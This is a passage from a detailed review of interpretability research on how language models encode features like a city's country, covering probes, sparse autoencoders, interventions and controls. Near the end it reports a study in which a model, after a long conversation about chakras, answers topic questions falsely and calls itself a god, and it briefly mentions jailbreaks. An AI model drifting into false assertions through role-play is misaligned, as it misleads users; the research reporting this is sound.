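They ran each word through the model at the end of a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then computed L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China and checked whether L·Beijing was the closest vector among those for all the words in the task.

The following numbers are invented to show why L can help. In each state, the first number depends on the country, the second is 2 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the third depends on spelling.

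| Word | Hidden state | After L removes the spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Athens | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| China | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Beijing | (4, 2, −2) | (4, 2) |

With the full states, Athens − Greece + China is (4, 2, 4). This point is 6 away from Beijing but only about 3.2 from Athens, so the nearest word is wrong. Applying L gives (4, 2), which is exactly what L gives for Beijing.

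In the real model, using L instead of the raw hidden states produced the rise from 47 to 80 percent mentioned earlier. For capitals, arithmetic with L was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. A matrix built from token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. For most tasks, summing all heads' OV maps worked less well than using the better of the two selective matrices, so the choice of heads matters.

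Together, the 80 OV maps cover all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. To find out how many dimensions the arithmetic needs, Feucht and colleagues kept only the r directions that L stretches most and set the others to zero. Accuracy held up with r as low as 256. A sixteenth of the dimensions is therefore enough to preserve the relation between countries and capitals, though this is still far more than a single direction.

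The study is about the relation as a map, but it also has a consequence for readouts. Suppose that after L, every capital equals its country plus the same vector v. Then for any w at right angles to v,

w · capital = w · country + w · v = w · country.

Every such readout gives Athens the same value as Greece, and Beijing the same value as China. In the invented example, v is (0, 2) and w can be (1, 0), which gives 1 for both Greek words and 4 for both Chinese ones. If the analogy were exact, a readout of "which country is this about" would therefore work for both countries and their capitals, provided the countries still differ in a direction perpendicular to v. A nearest-word test with 80 percent accuracy shows only that the analogy holds approximately, and the researchers didn't test such a readout. One could test it by fitting w on country names and applying it to capitals.

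The experiment provides little evidence about different wordings of the same thing. Each word appeared after one fixed phrase, and no description like "the country of the Great Wall" replaced "China". When Feucht and colleagues repeated the test without the phrase, accuracy for the capitals of common countries rose slightly.

### Changing the country and the question separately

If the model stores the country apart from the relation, it should be possible to change either and leave the other alone. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B, with the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. They used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 entries at each layer and looked for groups of entries that were active together:

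1. In each layer, keep the five most active entries at every token of the prompt.
2. Connect two entries in neighbouring layers if their activity across the tokens has a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove entries that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large collection of text.
4. Treat each connected group that remains as a component.

A group mattered if removing it changed the model's answers. Removing the China component from a question about China's capital changed the top answers to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals of other countries. Removing the component for capitals changed the top tokens to "the" and "China".

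Prompts about China's capital and prompts about its currency produced the same main China component, a kind of sharing that output equivalence misses. For each country, the researchers kept only the entries that appeared for all three relations, and for each relation, only the entries that appeared for all ten countries.

They then removed the components for the country or relation in the question and strengthened those for another. To check that the components worked in other contexts, they tested them on a question format they had not used to find them.

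| What they changed | Success with whole components | Success with the single most influential entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The model answered a question about China's currency with "English" after the researchers switched the country to Nigeria and the relation to language. The better results for whole components suggest that each feature spans several directions and layers.

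Deng and colleagues thus have evidence for country components that work across relations and relation components that work across countries. Each autoencoder entry starts from a linear readout, but the study measured how well the components change answers, not how accurately they detect a country. The China component could partly track the word "China", which appeared in every prompt about the country. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, where a hidden state is still close to the word's embedding. Most relation components were in later layers.

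The researchers also had to choose the components partly by hand. The automatic descriptions of individual entries were little help, and none of those for the components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

### A city's country, continent and language

The attribute "located in France" is hard to isolate because it occurs with other attributes. Paris, for example, is also in Europe, and people there speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find a part of the hidden state that carries one attribute without the others, using 3,552 cities and four other kinds of entity, including Nobel laureates.

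The test swaps this part between two prompts. Suppose the model is reading a question about Paris, and h′ is its hidden state at "Tokyo" in another text. If P is the projection onto the proposed country subspace, the swap replaces the state h at "Paris" with

h + P(h′ − h).

If the subspace carries only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answers change as intended. The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answers stay the same. The final score averages the two.

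The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over all kinds of entity. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by repeatedly making swaps and adjusting the subspace until the answers change as intended. MDAS also trains the subspace so that swaps leave the other attributes unchanged.

| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
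| Swapping the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this formula, a method that changes nothing would score about 50 percent, because it would almost always fail on Cause and almost always succeed on Iso. The autoencoder scored slightly below 50 percent, the probe scored close to it, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it. The probe's result fits the earlier evidence that a good direction for reading a feature may be a poor one for changing it.

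For cities, MDAS could separate language from continent but not country from language. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs of attributes, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than any one method. The model may work out the language from the country in a later layer. If so, the same representation carries both "in France" and "French-speaking" until then, and no subspace could change one without the other. Country and continent are an odd pair to separate because a city in Japan has to be in Asia, so a model that changes both could be reasoning correctly.

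The attributes became easier to separate in later layers. For the country subspace that MDAS found, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

RAVEL tests sharing more thoroughly than the earlier studies, because it scores each subspace on cities or question formats that weren't part of its training. It gives weaker evidence about linear readouts. Because the projection P is linear, the swap moves a fixed set of weighted sums from one state to another, but later layers could combine those sums non-linearly. Suppose a two-dimensional subspace holds (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for cities in France, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for cities in Japan. Swapping these values would change the answer correctly every time, yet no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the countries. Establishing a linear readout of "located in France" would also require fitting a linear classifier inside the subspace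 and testing it on new cities.

Later benchmarks have adopted the task. *MIB* (2025) uses the country, continent and language of cities, and reports that methods can generally locate and separate these attributes. Newer methods haven't necessarily improved on DAS (2023). The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) did worse than DAS in all six of its RAVEL comparisons, though it beat the other published methods in all but one.

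*SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to score sparse autoencoders, changing a chosen set of entries instead of a subspace. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* to select the entries involved in representing a city's country in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The procedure selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 entries, depending on the type of autoencoder. The researchers then removed one entry at a time in many contexts and recorded how the token scores changed.

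If an entry stood for "located in France" and had a fixed effect on the output, removing it should always move the scores in about the same direction. Among entries active in at least eight contexts, this was true of only 5 out of 7,715 in one autoencoder, 14 out of 1,167 in another and 6 out of 1,750 in the third. Between 14 and 36 percent had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and nearly all the rest showed no simple pattern. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a France entry might make "Japan" more likely in one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish in another.

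The entry applies the same weights to the hidden state in every context, and removing it always changes the state along the same direction. The variation comes from later layers, which combine this change with the rest of the text.

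## Testing whether a direction keeps its meaning

A readout direction that separates texts about France from texts about South Korea may reflect a chance pattern in the sample, or something that accompanies France in those texts but not in others, such as the French language. Three tests can help detect these problems, though a direction that passes one may fail another. A researcher can compare the probe's accuracy with chance, try the probe on kinds of text missing from its training set, and change the hidden state along the direction to see how the model's output changes.

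### Ruling out chance

A linear readout can match arbitrary labels on about as many texts as the hidden state has dimensions, and a probe that only has to separate two labels can often fit more. For example, there are eight ways to label three points in a plane with two labels, and a straight line can separate the labels in all eight unless the points lie on one line. With four points, a line can separate the labels in at most 14 of the 16 ways. In general, if the hidden states have d dimensions and no special alignment, a probe with an offset can fit every labelling of d + 1 states and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1). For Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096, so a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 texts and half the labellings of 8,194. A perfect score on the texts used for fitting therefore means almost nothing unless there are many thousands of texts.

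Held-out texts solve this problem because random labels follow no rule, so a probe fitted to them does no better than chance on new cases. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned random labels to 1,000 hidden states in each of three models. On held-out states, the probe's accuracy averaged about 48 percent and never exceeded 53 percent in any layer. The same kind of probe reached at least 99 percent when the labels recorded whether the model had received the image. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran a similar control on 13 language models. Probes sorted prompts into three classes with 69 to 91 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 33 percent, which is chance, when the labels were shuffled.

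Held-out texts are less of a safeguard when they share words with the training texts, since a probe can memorise each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this helps. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for probes that read parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks.

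| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random label per word (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the large non-linear one learns randomly assigned labels almost as well. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6 percent, but more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from it.

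For continents, the equivalent control would assign each country a random continent and keep it in every description of that country. If a probe predicted the random continents nearly as well as the real ones, it would have learned to identify individual countries, and its success with "Europe" would be weak evidence for a continent feature.

Selectivity is a disputed way to choose between probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it favours probes that are bad at memorising, whether or not they are good at finding what a model encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, although the control task is supposed to depend on the probe alone. These are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity, but the control score is still a useful baseline for one probe on one set of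 hidden states.

A baseline also has to preserve any irrelevant pattern in the real labels. Suppose 80 percent of the news articles in a sample are about France, and 80 percent of the recipes are about South Korea. A probe that only detects news articles will score 80 percent at distinguishing the two countries. If we shuffle all the country labels together, the baseline is 50 percent, and the probe seems to have detected the country. If we shuffle them separately within the articles and within the recipes, the baseline is also 80 percent, so the probe does no better than the baseline.

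Some recent studies use controls of this kind. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shuffled labels within groups and got a score of 0.578 instead of 0.5, so it uses 0.578 as the baseline for its real score of 0.827. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone could predict success. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a comparison with the best classifier built from surface differences between the texts.

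### Training on some contexts and testing on others

A probe that beats all these baselines may still use different information in different kinds of text. Suppose half of the texts name the country and the other half describe it. Here are three ways a model could arrange the four hidden states, using invented numbers.

| Arrangement | France, named | South Korea, named | France, described | South Korea, described |
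| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Crossed | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Parallel | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

In each arrangement, a single linear readout separates the countries perfectly across both kinds of text. Its weights are (1, −1, 1, −1) for the separate arrangement, (0, 1) for the crossed and (1, 0) for the parallel. An ordinary probe would find these weights and reach 100 percent accuracy each time.

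If the probe is fit only on texts that name the country, its direction runs from the South Korea state to the France state, and its threshold is halfway between them. In the separate arrangement, the direction is (1, −1, 0, 0), which gives 0 for both descriptions, so the probe cannot distinguish them. In the crossed arrangement, the direction is (4, 2), which gives −6 for the description of France and 6 for that of South Korea, so the probe misclassifies both. The probe classifies both descriptions correctly only in the parallel arrangement, where the direction is (2, 0).

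Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of this kind of transfer. Bernardi and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to study recordings from the brain. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, define it for k variables with two values each:

1. Choose the variable to test, and fix the other k − 1 variables at one setting.
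2. Fit a linear decoder for the chosen variable on contexts with that setting.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other 2^(k−1) − 1 settings.
4. Repeat with every setting as the training set, and average the results.

The parallelism score measures the geometry directly. Each setting of the other variables gives a vector from the average state for one value of the chosen variable to the average state for the other value. The score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. For the country, the score is 0 in the separate arrangement, −0.6 in the crossed one and 1 in the parallel one. The corresponding CCGP values are 50, 0 and 100 percent.

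The two measures don't always agree. If we add 10 to the first number of both descriptions in the parallel arrangement, the parallelism score is still 1, but the probe fitted on names now assigns both descriptions to France. Two displacements 60 degrees apart have a parallelism score of only 0.5, but a probe can still transfer perfectly between them.

Alleman and colleagues found that a trained network can have good decoding but poor transfer. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters into two classes. The classes were easy to decode whether the neurons used ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. But the tanh networks had higher CCGP and parallelism scores, while the ReLU networks kept more of the differences between clusters in the same class.

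All three arrangements in the table satisfy the working definition. Under this definition, we can't use the test set to choose the weights, but we can use other texts of the same kinds. If we could use texts of only some of those kinds, the separate and crossed arrangements would fail.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" and had to answer "left" or "right", with feedback after every trial. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that tracks the current rule can adjust its answers to every word after a single mistake, whereas a model that has memorised word-answer pairs must relearn each one. Zeng and Wang called a session "inference present" if the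 model did better than chance on the next new word after its first mistake.

To measure CCGP for the rule, they fitted a decoder on two of the words and tested it on the other two.

| Feature | Measure | Inference absent | Inference present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current rule | Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Current rule | CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Current rule | Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
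| Which word | Ordinary decoding | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Which word | CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Which word | Parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 |

Inference was associated with a rule direction that transferred better between words, while the representation of the words themselves hardly differed. Ordinary decoding of the rule improved almost as much as CCGP, so these figures alone don't show that the shared direction matters more than having information about the rule at all.

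Zeng and Wang therefore also trained models to make the displacements parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent. Such training changes many weights, so some of the gain could have another cause. But accuracy on the first new word rose by 21 percentage points when they trained the geometry of the higher layers and by only 5 points when they trained that of the lower layers. This difference is harder to explain as a general effect of extra training.

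### Changing the state along the direction

Transfer between contexts doesn't show that the model uses the direction. After post-training, for example, information can stay decodable even when the model's decisions no longer depend on it. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions have limits too. If changing a layer changes how often a model refuses requests, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. But other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the same change may not work on new jailbreak attempts.

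If a direction means "France", changing it should also have the effects that this meaning predicts. Adding the direction should favour "Paris" after a question about a capital and "euro" after a question about a currency, and it should not change the answer to a sum. A direction that raised the score of "Paris" after every prompt would fail this test. So the varied effects that Hoang and colleagues found when they removed single autoencoder entries do not prove that those entries lack a fixed meaning. One would have to check whether the effect varies with the question in the way a fixed meaning predicts.

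Researchers often remove a direction instead of adding it. If w has length one, the changed state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing a probe's direction doesn't show whether a model needed the feature, whether or not the model's accuracy drops much. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On that task, removing the probe's direction lowered one model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe fitted on the changed states was as accurate as the old one.

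Jiang's explanation is that a model can store a feature twice, as in the earlier example with the states (1, 1) and (0, 0), so removing one copy leaves the other. Accuracy falls sharply if later layers use the removed copy, even though the information is still present. If they use the remaining copy, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model may depend completely on the information.

Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, deals with such copies by fitting a probe, removing its directions, and repeating this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang found that the full procedure reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent in two pretrained models, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but the full procedure eliminated almost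 all of the model's accuracy on the same task. The procedure can miss information stored non-linearly, and the directions it removes may also carry other features.

Jiang also found that in every pretrained model, the layer where the probe was most accurate came several layers after the one where removal did the most damage. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can therefore lead to intervening at the wrong layer.

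### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the roughly 34 million features in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is the best-known example of a feature shared across contexts.

As a test of whether the entry was specific to the bridge, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 texts on which it was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Almost all the texts with the strongest activity referred to the bridge. The entry was also active, though less strongly, for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

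Testing the reverse, whether the entry responds to every mention of the bridge, is harder because it requires an unbiased sample of such mentions, and sparse features often miss some cases. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In each language, the Golden Gate entry was the most active one on average. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, which are a better test of transfer because the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

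They then fixed the entry's activity at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite this result against the objection that the entry merely correlates with the bridge. In their view, the entry's causal role, range and specificity together make it comparable to a human concept.

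The intervention shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. But it set the entry to ten times its maximum, far outside normal operation, so it is weaker evidence of what the entry does in an ordinary text about San Francisco. An autoencoder also uses separate weights to detect an entry and to write it back into the hidden state. The ratings, translations and pictures tested the detection weights, and the intervention tested the weights that write the entry back.

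The evidence is more precise for another entry in the study, which responded to division by zero and to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. Increasing its activity made the model invent an error message for correct code. When the code did contain the typo, pushing the activity far below zero made the model predict the output that the corrected code would have produced. Raising and lowering the activity thus had opposite effects, as they should if the entry represents "error in code". Templeton and colleagues chose their detailed examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so we can't tell from these cases how typical such entries are.

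### Other languages and other prompts

*Test, then Route* (2026) studied how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, and used probes to test transfer between languages. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a readout direction transferred across languages with a score of about 0.98, but the layer where the readout first worked sometimes differed between languages. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was layer 29 for Chinese, 32 for English, Hindi and Tamil, and 35 for Indonesian and Sinhala. Someone who tested only layer 30 might therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses the direction only for Chinese.

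Transfer is less complete for grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise grammatical English sentences. The probes also worked to some extent in other languages, where they generally did better than judgments based on the probability a model gives the whole sentence. On sentences that differed in plausibility instead of grammar, the probes did substantially worse than those probabilities, which suggests they measured grammar and not just how likely a sentence was.

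Directions shared across languages don't seem to depend much on translations in the training data. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained with different amounts of parallel English and Finnish text. Adding a vector to the models' hidden states made them continue an English story in nearly perfect Finnish, and the continuations still had something to do with the story. Models trained with more parallel text were not more fluent after this intervention.

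Whether different prompt styles share a task representation seems to depend on which part of the model one examines. Todd and colleagues derived function vectors from prompts that list examples, such as countries with their capitals. Davidson and colleagues later found that function vectors from written instructions come from mostly different attention heads. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another group of heads that the two styles share. When the unembedding was applied to these heads' outputs, the top tokens described the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B produced "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals ending in "Japan:", but "companies" for questions about who makes a product.

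On average across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73 percent of these heads. The criterion for counting a head was loose, since its top ten tokens had to include one matching word in only a tenth of the prompts. An intervention by Yang, Li and colleagues gives better evidence. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one style and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't say what to do. Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. The heads recovered between 10 and 90 percent of a task's performance.

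*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* also reports that a subspace in the middle to late layers keeps its structure across contexts. Interventions indicate that the model's predictions depend on this subspace.

### A direction that reversed during a conversation

Most of these tests use short texts. Lampinen and colleagues examined what happens to a direction for factual truth over the course of a conversation, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. A probe then classified each answer as true or false from the hidden state at "Yes" or "No".

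Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the true and false answers. The margin is

margin = the sum of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) over all questions q.

If the true answer "No" scores 2 and the false answer "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, the question adds −2. Shifting both scores equally doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means that false answers score higher than true ones overall.

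Researchers first fitted a probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then put new questions after a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow the announcement, and in one the model answers that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe's margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

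Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned which answer the model treats as correct behaviour, so they fitted a new one on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new probe identified true answers in both settings. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

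By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions about its topic was negative, while the margin for general questions was roughly unchanged. The model's answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation (%) | After the consciousness conversation (%) | After the chakra conversation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
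| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

A similar conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying another model's words. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect, and the margin hardly changed after one about a civilisation inside the sun. When the model criticised its own claims about chakras in an extra turn, the margin for questions about them moved part of the way back.

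The effect appeared in every layer from about a third of the way through the network onward. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so it could not be used to test the effect of longer conversations. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding truth directions, was even less reliable and often did worse than chance on general questions after a long conversation.

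Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model. The earlier hidden states came after the answer, so they used a different direction, fitted just before the answer to predict whether it would be "Yes". With no conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "No" more likely for questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, its effect was much the same before and after the conversation. This shows that the effect of an intervention can change with the context, but it doesn't test the causal role of the factuality direction.

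### Whether the feature moved

The reversal could mean that the feature moved, so that the model came to represent false claims about chakras as factual. It could also mean that the probe had never measured factuality, only a correlate such as "the answer expected here".

For the first probe, the second reading is very plausible. In ordinary prompts, the expected answer is also the true one, so a probe trained on them could have learned either. In the opposite-day prompts the two differ, and the probe's output matched the expected answer.

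The second probe is harder to explain in this way. The expected answer is true in ordinary prompts and false on opposite day, so a readout of "expected" alone would be right only half the time over an equal mix of both. However, the mix doesn't rule out every correlate. The assistant is playing a game on opposite day and evidently knows the real answers, whereas it makes its claims in earnest in the chakra conversation. A readout of "what this speaker would sincerely assert" would therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakra conversation. It would also flip between sides during the argument, change little after a story and recover after self-criticism. Lampinen and colleagues similarly favour role-play as an explanation over a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs.

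The entire direction probably didn't reverse, because the same readout still separated true from false general answers at the same point in the conversation. It is less clear whether the truth about chakras was still readable along some other direction. One could test this by fitting a probe on chakra questions with their true answers in some conversations, then testing it on other questions in other conversations. If one fixed readout worked both with and without a conversation, the original probe had found a correlate of the feature. If each setting needed its own readout, the model would be storing the feature differently in each. If no readout worked, the information would no longer be linearly decodable at that position. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probes only on general questions, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. The consciousness questions would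 be less suitable for this test because their true answers are more open to dispute.

The result may also depend on where the hidden state is read. In Hernandez and colleagues' Oslo experiment, the state at "England" often still gave the right capital when the model's answer was wrong. Lampinen and colleagues read the state at the answer, where the model has already combined the subject with the rest of the conversation. In a role-play where Marseille belongs to Italy, a France readout could likewise stay accurate at "Marseille" throughout but reverse at the "Yes" that follows "Is Marseille in Italy?"

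## How finely features should be divided

A sparse autoencoder may contain one entry for France in political news and another for France in travel writing, and researchers have to decide whether these are two features or two parts of one. Some features, such as the day of the week, need more than one direction. Researchers who test "the France direction" are therefore assuming both that France is one feature and that it has one direction.

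### Four ways to compare two directions

An SAE entry j has a direction d_j of length one and an activity h_j(c) in each context c. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three scores for a pair of entries:

1. Angle: the cosine similarity d_j · d_k.
2. Shared contexts: the average of h_j h_k over all contexts, divided by the square root of (average of h_j²) × (average of h_k²). The score is 0 if the entries are never active together and 1 if their activities are always proportional.
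3. Effect: remove each entry's contribution from the hidden state, record how the output changes, and compare the two changes with the same kind of normalised average.

Economy is a fourth criterion. Two directions count as one feature if a dictionary that replaces them with a single entry describes the hidden states at least as briefly. Peng and colleagues use a version of this criterion when they compare dictionaries by size and by entries per text.

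The table applies all four to three invented pairs of entries in a two-dimensional space.

| Pair | Angle | Shared contexts | Effect | Entries needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both directions are (1, 0). One entry is active for weak mentions of France, the other for strong ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), always equally active. The output is the sum of the two numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
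| Directions close to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), each active at strength 1 in a random half of contexts. The output is the second number | 0.98 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The first two pairs follow a proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that similarity by angle and similarity by shared contexts can differ completely. The third follows their proof that nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects, which happens when the output does not depend on what the directions have in common.

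The effect score in the first row is 0 even though removing either entry shifts the output in the same direction. When the output is a linear function of the hidden state, the effect score equals the shared-contexts score times the cosine between the two directions' effects, so entries that are never active together always score 0. This is a drawback for features that should hold across contexts. An entry for France in English text and another for France in French text would count as unrelated, even if both made "Paris" more likely after a question about the capital.

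Saurez and colleagues define a feature as a function of the context. Under this definition, two readouts carry the same feature when they give the same values in every context. The angle between the readouts isn't enough to determine this. In the earlier example with the states (1, 1) and (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both read "about France". Comparing shared contexts is closer to the definition, but the score depends on the sample. If every text about France in the sample is also in French, an entry for the country and an entry for the language can score 1.

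### Splitting

A larger dictionary often has several narrow entries where a smaller one has a single broad entry. Some of the extra entries capture information that the smaller dictionary misses. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary before they get entries of their own. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues took entries from a large dictionary that had no close counterparts in a small one and added them to the small one. This reduced the small dictionary's squared error by about 10 percent.

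The entries of the large dictionary could also be decomposed further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and accounted for 55 percent of the directions' variance.

Splitting can also occur when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, where the natural dictionary has two entries. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower training loss than the best two-entry dictionary for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and activity but not the number of entries, so it measures economy in only one of the two senses that Peng and colleagues use. We therefore can't count a model's features by counting the entries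 of a wide dictionary.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found one yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten dictionary entries. The entries were active on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no apparent shared meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these entries have different functions. A dictionary that is too small instead merges correlated features into one entry, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

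Splitting also makes it hard to match entries between dictionaries. Suppose a "country" entry in one dictionary corresponds to n entries in another, all with the same direction and each with an equal share of the squared activity. The shared-contexts score between the broad entry and each narrow one is then 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four entries and 0.1 for a hundred.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore divide each entry's squared activity among all the entries of the other dictionary in the way that minimizes the total mismatch. In a small model trained on children's stories, two entries from different training runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99 percent of the first entry's share went to the second, but this accounted for only 55 percent of the second's share. By this measure, two entries can be partly the same feature, and how much they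 match depends on which entry you start from.

### Absorption

Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "country" and (0, 1) the direction for "France". Texts about other countries have the state (1, 0), and texts about France have (1, 1), since France is a country. If a dictionary has one entry for each direction, a text about France activates both, and the total activity is 2. The dictionary could instead have a "France" entry along (1, 1), scaled to length one, and a "country" entry with the detection weights (1, −1). The country entry is active for other countries but gives 0 for France. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total activity for France falls from 2 to √2. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the France entry has absorbed part of "country".

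Shi and colleagues present a derivation of this kind, by Chanin and colleagues, for one family of dictionaries. It shows that absorption is advantageous in that family, but not that the best possible dictionary always has it. The hidden states are the same with or without absorption, and the readout (1, 0) still gives 1 for every country, so absorption is a fault of the dictionary rather than the model. Someone who looked only at the "country" entry would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent France as a country.

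Researchers usually measure absorption with spelling, because it is easy to check what letter a word begins with. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes one version of the test:

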